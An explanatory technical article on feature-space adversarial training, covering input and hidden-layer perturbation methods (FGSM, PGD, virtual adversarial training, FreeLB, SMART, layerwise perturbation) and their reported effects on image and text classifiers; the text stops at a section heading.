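# Feature-space adversarial training in vision and classical deep learning

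## What does it mean to perturb a hidden layer during training?

Feature-space adversarial training methods search for a small change to a neural network's hidden-layer activations (the values those layers output) that makes its answer worse, apply that change, and adjust the network to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary adversarial training does the same to the input, most often the pixels of an image. The feature-space variant dates back to 2013. Some researchers have used it to make classifiers harder to fool, and others to make them more accurate on unaltered data.

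A neural network computes in stages called layers. An image classifier receives an image x as a long list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and sends the output to the next layer. The last layer gives one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for a particular image are its activations. A layer's feature space is the set of all activations it could hold.

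Pick any hidden layer and the network f falls into two parts:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h is the part of the network up to and including the chosen layer, so h(x) is the list of activations there, and g is everything after it. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) use this split in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* and call g a sub-network. The network can be split at any layer. If the split is at layer 0, the input itself, h returns x unchanged and g is the whole network.

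### Attacks on the input

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. This loss, L(f(x), y), is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity being varied. Ordinary training computes the gradient for the weights and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

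The attack aims to find an adversarial example, which Croce and Hein (2020) define formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an image x that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is another image with legitimate pixel values, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier puts in a different class. A norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, gives the distance. The max norm (‖·‖∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm (‖·‖₂) is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The perturbation budget ε stands in for the judgement that the altered image still shows the same thing, which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

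Most of the experiments use a few public datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and ImageNet (much larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual max-norm budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and SVHN, while Croce and Hein test ImageNet models at 4/255. The MNIST budget can be this large because the pixels are mostly either ink or blank background. It still has a limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

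Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole budget in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

One computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (∇ₓ), keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that one then clips any value that has left the valid pixel range. The sign is enough because the max norm limits each pixel separately. If the loss were linear around x, its change would be the sum, over all pixels, of slope times movement, so the loss would increase most when every pixel moved by the full ε in the direction of its own slope.

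Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255 the shift is about 9.6. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

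Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can miss the point where the loss is highest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. In the version used for training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the search starts at a random point within ε of the original image. Each step computes the gradient at the current point and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value is then projected back to the nearest permitted value. (The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps of 2 with an ε of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more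 than ε, so the search can reach the edge of the permitted region and continue along it.

Input-space adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem, which in the notation above is

min_θ E max_δ L(g(h(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for all the weights, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the training data. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximisation is the attack: for each image, find the permitted δ that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep even that damage small. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images the procedure runs PGD with the weights frozen, then updates the weights as though the altered images were ordinary training data. A classical result called Danskin's theorem says that the gradient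 at the worst δ is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its smoothness conditions do not hold for standard networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately, so the case for the procedure rests on experiment. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss on every image would amount to a guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the answer.

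Papers on these methods report two figures for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a named attack tries to alter each image within a stated limit. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack, so a weak attack can produce a misleadingly high figure. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to address this problem.

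### Moving the attack inside the network

The feature-space objective differs from the input-space one by the position of a bracket:

min_θ E max_δ L(g(h(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) makes the same comparison between perturbing the input and perturbing a hidden layer. In the hidden-layer case, the image enters the network unchanged, h computes its activations at the chosen layer, and the perturbation is then added to them. The perturbation has one entry for each activation in that layer. FGSM and PGD both still apply, using the gradient with respect to the activations instead of the pixels.

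The attacker in this objective is hypothetical. Someone trying to fool a deployed classifier can give it an altered image but normally cannot edit its activations, and Casper and colleagues say that an attacker with such access is not the threat they have in mind. The perturbation is applied only during training. The layers in h still learn, because h(x) depends on their weights and the outer minimisation updates them, but they process only clean images during training. Whether hardening g protects the whole network against altered pixels is a separate question.

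Perturbing a hidden layer can also produce activations that no input could. For example, if the layer ends with a rectifier, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, its activations are never negative, but the search can still push one down to −0.2. Casper and colleagues note that the map from inputs to hidden states does not usually cover the whole feature space. To limit how far the search can go, they clip the perturbed activations to the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the same batch. They also see the extra freedom as an advantage, because it might expose failures that a search over inputs would miss.

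Searching for a perturbation at a hidden layer can also take less computation. With seven PGD steps, input-space training runs forward and backward through the entire network seven times to build the perturbation, and once more to update the weights. When the search takes place at a hidden layer, h(x) stays the same, so the procedure computes it once and repeats only the work in g. The closer the layer is to the output, the less computation the search takes. Single-step attacks can reduce computation further. Backpropagation computes gradients from the loss back to the input, so one backward pass gives the gradient at every hidden layer as well as at the input. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, use this in a more general objective that perturbs several layers at once, counting the input as layer 0.

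The limit on perturbation size, ε, is harder to choose for a hidden layer than for pixels. Anyone can see what a limit of 8/255 on pixels means by looking at the picture, and the same limit applies to every pixel because all pixels share one scale. Activations lack both properties. Casper and colleagues observe that each neuron may have its own distribution of values, so a change of 0.1 could be negligible for one neuron and enormous for its neighbour. They therefore tried a normalised distance alongside the plain norm. The network can also rescale its own activations as it learns, which further complicates the choice of ε.

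### Activations, codes and word vectors

Most of the work on images perturbs the activations of the classifier itself, as in the objective above. Goodfellow and colleagues already discuss whether it is better to perturb the input, the hidden layers or both, and they credit earlier experiments on hidden layers to Szegedy and colleagues. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) borrow the "uncertainty set" from robust optimisation, which is the set of points around a training example that the model should handle as well as the example itself. They give every perturbed layer its own uncertainty set, instead of using one only at the input. Their main aim is regularisation, which means keeping a network from fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

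"Latent adversarial training" has more than one meaning in this literature. Kumari and colleagues use it for a particular way of fine-tuning an image classifier that has already been through input-space adversarial training. Casper and colleagues use it for the feature-space objective in general, which they apply to language models as well as image classifiers. "Latent" in these titles just means "hidden".

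The word has a different sense in work on generative models, which produce images from a short list of numbers called a code. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, perturb the code. An encoder network turns an image x into its code z = enc(x), a decoder network dec turns codes back into images, and the attack solves

max_ζ L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

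The perturbation ζ changes the code in a network outside the classifier. The classifier receives a complete image, so all its layers process the result. Stutz and colleagues call such an image an on-manifold adversarial example, where the manifold is the comparatively thin region of pixel space that contains realistic images. Changing the code tends to alter something recognisable, such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary pixel attacks add what looks like noise.

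Such changes can turn a 5 into a genuine 6, in which case the classifier would be right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues therefore require that the original class still be the most probable one for the altered image. To enforce this, they train a separate encoder and decoder for each class, which in effect confines the search to images of that class. They limit movement in the code to η = 0.3, which is unrelated to the customary 0.3 limit on changes to MNIST pixels.

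Text presents another difficulty because words are discrete, and no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, instead perturb the word vectors (also called embeddings), the lists of a few hundred numbers that the network first looks up for each word. They join the vectors of a whole text into one long list and move it a Euclidean distance ε in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label. In the notation f(x) = g(h(x)), h is the lookup table and g is the rest of the classifier. Casper and colleagues likewise remark that word embeddings can be viewed as a language model's first hidden state.

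The perturbed vector does not correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so nobody could type it in. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues present their method as a way to regularise a classifier, not as a defence.

Some methods with similar names change only pixels and use hidden activations to decide how. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a method that alters the pixels of a batch of images, within an ordinary pixel budget, to move the batch's features as far as possible from those of the original batch. It measures the separation by optimal transport distance, the smallest total distance over all ways of matching one set of points to the other. The search doesn't use the labels. The method is input-space adversarial training with an unusual inner objective, because each gradient step changes an image,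 ε limits the pixel changes, and the altered image goes through the whole network.

Kumari and colleagues also describe an attack of this mixed type, called Latent Attack. It first finds a harmful change to the activations of a hidden layer, as feature-space training would. It then searches for a pixel perturbation μ that makes h(x + μ) as close as possible to the harmful activations, and alternates between the two searches. The second search is necessary because there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces exactly those activations.

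## How can a perturbation be bounded when the network can rescale its own activations?

A budget ε on hidden activations is meaningful only relative to their usual size, which the feature-space objective does not hold fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem in 2014, when their results on hidden layers differed from those of a paper published a year earlier.

### An early disagreement about hidden layers

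In the earlier paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name. They trained a small MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size trained with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout (switching off random units during training).

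Szegedy and colleagues saw the improvement only when they generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer, kept a separate pool for each, and used each pool to train all the layers above it. Examples for the higher layers seemed "significantly more useful" than examples for the input or the lower layers. They presented this as an initial observation, gave no layer-by-layer figures, and left a systematic comparison to future work.

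Goodfellow and colleagues also applied their one-step attack, FGSM, to hidden layers and called the results inconsistent. Much of their work used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so its output is unbounded. When they perturbed the hidden layers of networks with unbounded units, training made the activations so large that the perturbations stopped mattering. They concluded that with such units it is usually better to perturb only the input. On MNIST, perturbing the input cut a maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version of the network averaged 0.782% over five runs. They give no comparable figures for the hidden-layer runs.

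Networks with saturating units, whose outputs level off, behaved differently. In one such network, the Rust model, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the 2013 result also came from a saturating network, which used sigmoid units with outputs between 0 and 1.

The two papers also used different attacks, and this may matter as much as the units. FGSM uses a perturbation of fixed size, whereas Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They describe applying this search to images. If they also ran it on hidden layers, larger activations would not have protected the network, because the search would have returned a proportionally larger change.

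Part of the disagreement is about which layer to perturb rather than about scale. Goodfellow and colleagues never got their best hidden-layer results by perturbing the last hidden layer. They explain that only one linear layer and the final conversion to probabilities come after it, and a linear function cannot stay flat around each training point while also giving different answers at different points. The remaining layer therefore cannot represent the function that this training requires, and the network underfits. Yet the "higher" layer that Szegedy and colleagues found so useful to perturb was presumably the last one, since their network had only two hidden layers. Neither paper reports an experiment that would settle this.

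### How rescaling defeats the budget

A two-unit example shows why large activations make a fixed budget useless. Suppose a hidden layer outputs h = (0.3, 0.2) for some image, the next layer has weights w = (1, −1), and the classifier chooses class A when the score w·h is positive. The score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the classifier chooses A.

If a perturbation can change each activation by at most 0.1, the worst one lowers the first activation and raises the second, giving (0.2, 0.3) and a score of −0.1. The score drops by 0.2 and the label flips.

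Now suppose we multiply both activations by 10 and divide both weights by 10. The layer outputs (3, 2), the weights are (0.1, −0.1), and the score is still 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With the same budget, the worst perturbation gives (2.9, 2.1) and a score of 0.29 − 0.21 = 0.08. The score drops by only 0.02, so the label doesn't change. To flip it, an attacker would need to move each activation by more than 0.5, compared with just over 0.05 before.

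The classifier still computes the same function of the image. Any change to the pixels that would have moved the old activations by 0.1 moves the new ones by 1, and it flips the label if it did before. Robustness has improved tenfold when measured in feature space but is unchanged when measured on images.

A perturbation with a max-norm budget of ε can lower a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Scaling the activations up by c and the weights down by c reduces this limit to ε‖w‖₁/c, which approaches zero as c grows. The limit under the Euclidean norm is also divided by c. In a rectifier network, multiplying the weights and biases that feed a layer by c and dividing the weights that leave it by c rescales the activations without changing any output, because the rectifier of cz is c times the rectifier of z for any positive c. Maxout units scale the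 same way.

Gradient descent can reduce the loss on a perturbed example by making the activations larger. This loss depends on the score minus the worst drop, and larger activations increase the score without changing the worst drop, even if the weights leaving the layer do not shrink. Weight decay discourages this but does not prevent it, since larger activations usually require larger incoming weights.

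### Ways to fix the scale

Saturating units limit this problem. If every activation lies between 0 and 1, the scores of two inputs can differ by at most ‖w‖₁, while a perturbation with budget ε can move a score by ε‖w‖₁. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation can therefore always move the score by at least a tenth of the largest possible difference between inputs. The network can reduce the perturbation's effect a little by pushing its activations to 0 and 1, but it cannot scale them up any further.

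Another remedy, tried by Goodfellow and colleagues, is to rotate the vector of activations instead of adding something to it. In the example, (0.3, 0.2) points about 33.7 degrees above the first axis, and the label changes at 45 degrees, so a rotation of a little over 11.3 degrees flips the answer. The rescaled vector (3, 2) points in the same direction, so the same rotation flips its answer too. Goodfellow and colleagues could train maxout networks with rotations applied to the hidden layers, but this regularised the networks much less than adding perturbations to the input did.

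A third possibility is to tie the budget to the size of the activations. In the example, a budget of one third of the largest activation is 0.1 before rescaling and 1 after it, and the worst drop is 0.2 both times. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa instead multiply ε at each layer by the range of that layer's gradients, which shrink when the network scales its activations up. In the example, the gradient of the score with respect to h goes from (1, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), so their rule would shrink the budget tenfold while the activations grew tenfold. Their networks are still partly protected, because they place each perturbation after a batch normalisation layer, which standardises activations using the mean and variance of the current batch.

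The remaining approach is to standardise the representation itself and then perturb it by a fixed amount. Its clearest test came from text.

### Normalised word vectors

A text classifier learns its word vectors along with its other weights. Miyato and colleagues saw that it could therefore make any bounded perturbation insignificant by learning vectors with a very large norm, and they called this a "pathological solution". To rule it out, they replaced the vector v_k of each word k with a normalised version:

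v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) = Σ_j f_j v_j and Var(v) = Σ_j f_j (v_j − E(v))²

Here f_j is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the operations apply to each vector entry separately. Every entry then has mean 0 and variance 1 across running text. If training multiplied all the vectors by 10, the normalised vectors would stay the same.

This also makes the budget easier to interpret. On the IMDB film reviews, each word vector has 256 entries and the average review has 239 words, so its word vectors, joined end to end, form a vector of about 61,000 numbers with a Euclidean length of roughly 250. Miyato and colleagues found that an ε of 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well.

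The constraint applies to the average over running text, so a rare word can still have large entries. A word that accounts for one in every 10,000 could have an entry as large as 100 without pushing the variance above 1. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but normalisation limits the scale of a rare word less tightly than the scale of the vocabulary as a whole.

With s for the joined, normalised vectors of a text and y for its label, the single step away from the correct answer is

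r_adv = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, with g = ∇_s log p(y | s)

Training adds the loss at s + r_adv to the ordinary loss at s, and treats r_adv as a constant when it updates the weights.

### Attacking without labels

The formula for r_adv needs the correct label, so it works only on labelled texts. Virtual adversarial training removes that requirement. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced it as a way to make a classifier's predictions smooth around every training input. In place of the loss on the correct label, it looks at how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moves when the input moves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The attack looks for the perturbation r within the budget that maximises

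KL[ p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) ]

and training then reduces this worst-case divergence. Putting the probability of the correct label in place of the divergence gives back ordinary adversarial training.

One gradient step from s does not work here. At r = 0 the two distributions are identical, the divergence is at its minimum, and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore start from a small random vector d and compute

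r_v-adv = ε g / ‖g‖₂, with g = the gradient of KL[ p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + d) ] at s + d

Close to s, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the predictions curve in each direction. The gradient at d is then about Hd. Multiplying a random vector by H stretches it most along the direction of greatest curvature, so even one multiplication turns it towards the most damaging direction. (Repeating the multiplication is the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant direction.)

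Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) report in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that the approximate gradient takes no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes. They chose the word "virtual" because the method finds the adversarial direction without a label, so the direction changes the prediction but may not make it worse. With a small addition that rewards confident predictions, the method gave the best results of its time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 for semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

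### What normalised perturbations did for text classifiers

The text experiments used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. Miyato and colleagues pretrained it to predict the next word, then trained it to classify. The baseline had this pretraining and dropout on the word vectors, and all the methods used the normalised vectors. For each method they tuned only the dropout rate and ε, on held-out data. The test error rates were as follows, where "both" means that both adversarial losses were used together.

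| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (electronics reviews, 2 classes) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 (news articles, 55 topics) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
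| Rotten Tomatoes (short film-review snippets, 2 classes) | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia pages, 14 categories) | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. Virtual adversarial training lowered it further on four of them, but did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on nearly eight million unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on fewer than ten thousand short labelled ones, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Adding the adversarial loss on the labelled texts reduced the error to 16.6%.

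The 5.91% error on IMDB roughly matched the best published result, 5.94%, which came from a more elaborate network that read each review in both directions. On RCV1, a bidirectional version of Miyato and colleagues' network reduced the error further, to 6.68%.

They ran a control with random perturbations of comparable size to check whether noise could produce the same gains with less computation. On IMDB, test error was 7.20% with noise on the labelled texts and 6.78% with noise on both labelled and unlabelled texts. The second setup gave about 40% of the improvement that virtual adversarial training achieved. Noise is the weaker regulariser because, as with pixels, its contributions mostly cancel.

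Normalisation alone barely raised the baseline's error rate, which was 7.33% on IMDB and 0.87% on DBpedia without it, and 7.39% and 0.90% with it. The results do not include adversarial training on unnormalised vectors, which would directly test how much the network weakens the perturbation by enlarging them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that closing the loophole changed what the classifier learned. If training cannot enlarge the word vectors, it can make the classifier resist perturbations only by rearranging them. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because pretraining on next-word prediction gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the 19th, and after virtual adversarial training the 21st, so a small perturbation of "good" was less likely to lead to "bad". The cosine distance between the two words,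 which depends on their directions and not their lengths, rose from 0.361 to about 0.46, compared with 0.377 after training with random noise.

### Pretrained text encoders

By 2019, in most work on text classification, researchers fine-tuned a large pretrained network such as BERT or RoBERTa on each task. Two groups added perturbed word vectors to the fine-tuning and tested on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with an overall score.

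*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) runs two or three PGD steps on the vectors of word fragments. Each step requires a backward pass, which also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Ordinary PGD training uses only the weight gradient from the final step. FreeLB averages the weight gradients over all the steps and then updates the weights once, as though the batch had contained every perturbation. It keeps the same dropout pattern through all the steps so that the network doesn't change during the attack.

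FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models from 88.5 to 88.8. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has only about 2,500 training examples, RoBERTa's median development-set accuracy over five runs rose from 85.6% to 88.1%. The standard deviation across runs of the same method was 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Plain PGD on the word vectors reached 87.4%, so much of the gain came simply from perturbing those vectors. On school science questions, FreeLB raised accuracy from 64.4% to 65.4% on the hard questions and from 84.1% to 84.8% on the easy ones.

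*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) returned to the label-free objective. It penalizes the largest change in the model's output that a small perturbation of the word vectors can cause. For classification, this change is measured by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. A second penalty limits how far each update moves the model's predictions. On the GLUE development sets, SMART's RoBERTa model beat FreeLB on six of eight tasks, including RTE, where it reached 92.0% against FreeLB's 88.1%.

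Their ablation complicates the credit. With the smaller BERT model, RTE accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. It still reached 70.8% without the adversarial penalty and 71.2% without the other one, so on this small task either penalty alone did nearly all the work. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, the adversarial penalty accounted for most of a smaller gain: 84.5% for the baseline, 85.6% for the full method and 84.8% without it. The RTE gain with RoBERTa also did not show up on GLUE's hidden test set, where a single SMART model scored 87.9% and an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scored 88.2%. (An ensemble has an advantage, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

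Jiang and colleagues also tested on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to trip up existing models. With ANLI as the only training data, ordinary RoBERTa reached 51.9% accuracy on the test set and SMART reached 56.9%. Because ANLI consists of real sentences, this result is better evidence of resistance to difficult text than any measurement on perturbed vectors could be.

Neither method normalises the word vectors. Zhu and colleagues mention this as a difference from Miyato and colleagues and set a separate ε for each task, from 0.15 to 0.6 on the eight main ones. Jiang and colleagues limit the change in each entry to 0.00001. In principle, a network could therefore weaken the effect of either perturbation by enlarging its word vectors. This affects one of Zhu and colleagues' measurements. They report that the loss of a FreeLB model rises less than that of an ordinary model under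 perturbations of the same absolute size. A model whose word vectors had grown would look steadier on this test for that reason alone, and they do not report the sizes of the vectors.

Leaving the budget unnormalised may do little harm in fine-tuning, which starts from word vectors that already have a settled scale and lasts only a few passes through the data. In 2024, Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between plain and normalised budgets when fine-tuning pretrained image and language models. Goodfellow and colleagues saw activations grow in networks trained from scratch, where the scale has far longer to change.

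## Does perturbing hidden layers make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images?

Perturbing the hidden layers of an image classifier usually makes it more accurate on ordinary images. The reported gains range from under half a percentage point to about three points, and they tend to be smaller when the baseline is more accurate. Szegedy and colleagues saw such a gain in 2013, but their method was impractical for deep networks. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa found a procedure that needs much less computation and tried it on the deep image classifiers of 2017.

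### Reusing the last batch's gradients

Applying FGSM to hidden layers takes two forward-backward passes per batch, one to find the gradients and one to train the network on the perturbed activations. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa skip the first pass by perturbing each batch with gradients from the previous batch.

They add a small storage layer to every convolutional block, which consists of a convolution (a small table of weights that slides across the image), batch normalisation and a rectifier. The storage layer sits just after the batch normalisation. During the first batch it does nothing on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the gradient of the loss flows through it on its way to the earlier layers, and it keeps the sign of each entry. When the next batch arrives, the storage layer in block c changes the activations x_c to

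x_c + ε · r_c, with r_c = sign(∇_c L(previous batch))

The network computes its loss from these perturbed activations. The backward pass then updates the weights and overwrites r_c with new signs for the next batch. Each block adds its own perturbation, so later blocks receive activations that earlier blocks have already perturbed. Removing the storage layers after training leaves an ordinary classifier.

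The only overhead is the memory for the stored signs. A joint version averages the perturbed loss with the ordinary loss on the clean images. This loses much of the saving in computation, because each batch must go through the network both with and without the perturbation.

### Why another image's gradient does any harm

Ideally, the perturbation for each image would push it towards the class that the network most easily confuses it with. Finding that class for every image at every step would take too long, so the method reuses gradients from the previous batch. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa argue that a gradient from an image of a different class will push the current image's activations towards a wrong class. This requires that images in the same position in successive batches seldom share a label, and they found that any random shuffle of the data was good enough. With ten equally common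 classes, about one pair in ten shares a label.

The stored gradient points away from the previous image's class. Suppose that image showed a dog, and the network gave it probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct class, so the slopes are −0.3 for dog, +0.25 for cat and +0.05 for truck.

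If we add a step in this direction to the next image, a truck, the cat score rises by 0.20 relative to the truck score for each unit of step, so the truck moves towards "cat". The same step would have helped if the next image had been a cat. The step moves an image towards the class that the network confused the previous image with. With ten or a hundred classes, that is seldom the right class, so the step usually does harm.

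This arithmetic describes the final scores. It holds for a hidden layer only if the layers above respond to both images in roughly the same way, which has to be tested. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained a small CIFAR-10 network normally, to 92.4% accuracy, and then perturbed all its layers at test time with the previous image's gradients. Accuracy fell to 48.6% at ε = 0.05, 21.7% at 0.1 and 14.2% at 0.2. FGSM on the pixels, using each image's own gradients, reduced it to 53.3%, 41.6% and 33.9% at the same values of ε.

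They conclude that the layerwise perturbations are stronger. The comparison is loose, though, because FGSM applies ε once, to the pixels, while the layerwise method applies it at every layer, in units that depend on that layer's gradients. A more telling result is that the previous image's gradient had almost no effect when they applied it to the pixels alone. One plausible reason is that a unit in a deep layer plays a similar role in every image, whereas a given pixel may be part of a wheel in one photograph and of the sky in the next.

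In a plot of two CIFAR-10 classes, using features from the last hidden layer of a larger network, the stored gradients pushed examples across the class boundary, while random perturbations of the same intensity left the classes cleanly separated.

### Gains on CIFAR and ImageNet

The main experiments used VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and two residual networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, which have 20 and 56 layers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its own input. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), with random left-right flips as the only data augmentation and no dropout. Each reported accuracy is the average on clean test images over five runs.

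| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Layerwise perturbation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.1 ± 0.3 | 92.65 ± 0.2 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.27 ± 0.4 | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 91.53 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.2 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 64.0 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 68.2 ± 0.4 | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 3.2 |

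On ImageNet, they trained AlexNet, an already dated network from 2012, for 60 epochs with and without the perturbations. Accuracy was 59.2% with the perturbations and 56.1% without them. They report one figure for each condition and no measure of spread.

The VGG gain on CIFAR-10 is close to the run-to-run spread. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which the paper does not specify, the method with the lower average would score higher in about one in sixteen comparisons of single runs. Averages over five runs vary less, so the gain is probably real, but it amounts to 55 of the 10,000 test images. The CIFAR-100 gains are several times larger than the spread.

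The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10, 2.57 points for ResNet-56, is measured against a low baseline. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, reports an error of 6.97% for ResNet-56, or 93.03% accuracy. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's baseline is a point and a half lower. Against the original figure, the gain shrinks to about 1.1 points. For ResNet-20 there is no gain, since the original paper reports 91.25% without any perturbation and the layerwise method reached 91.1%.

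Augmentation is part of the explanation. The original paper also trained on random crops, which shift the image by a few pixels and give the network more varied examples. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa used only flips, and their ordinary ResNets began to overfit, so they stopped those runs early and reported the best results. The perturbed networks needed no early stopping. The comparison is fair because both columns of the table use the same augmentation, but overfitting was severe and any good regulariser would have helped. The results are therefore weaker evidence about networks already trained with crops.

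Their WideResNet experiment did use crops. WideResNets are residual networks with many more channels per layer. WRN-28-10, which has 28 layers and 36.5 million weights, was among the best CIFAR classifiers of its day. The joint version of layerwise training reduced its error from 4.00% to 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 17.1% on CIFAR-100.

Those baselines, however, come from *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), the paper that introduced the architecture, and Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa did not rerun them. The earlier paper reports medians over five runs of 200 epochs each, while the layerwise runs apparently followed the 300-epoch schedule of the other CIFAR experiments, with the learning rate falling at different points. Small differences in setup can matter at this level of accuracy: in *Wide Residual Networks*, standardising the pixels differently raised the same network's error from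 4.00% to 4.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.25% to 20.50% on CIFAR-100. Much of the CIFAR-10 gain of 0.38 points could come from the schedule. The CIFAR-100 gain of 2.15 points is harder to attribute to such differences, though a rerun baseline would have shown how much of it came from the perturbations.

### Comparison with dropout

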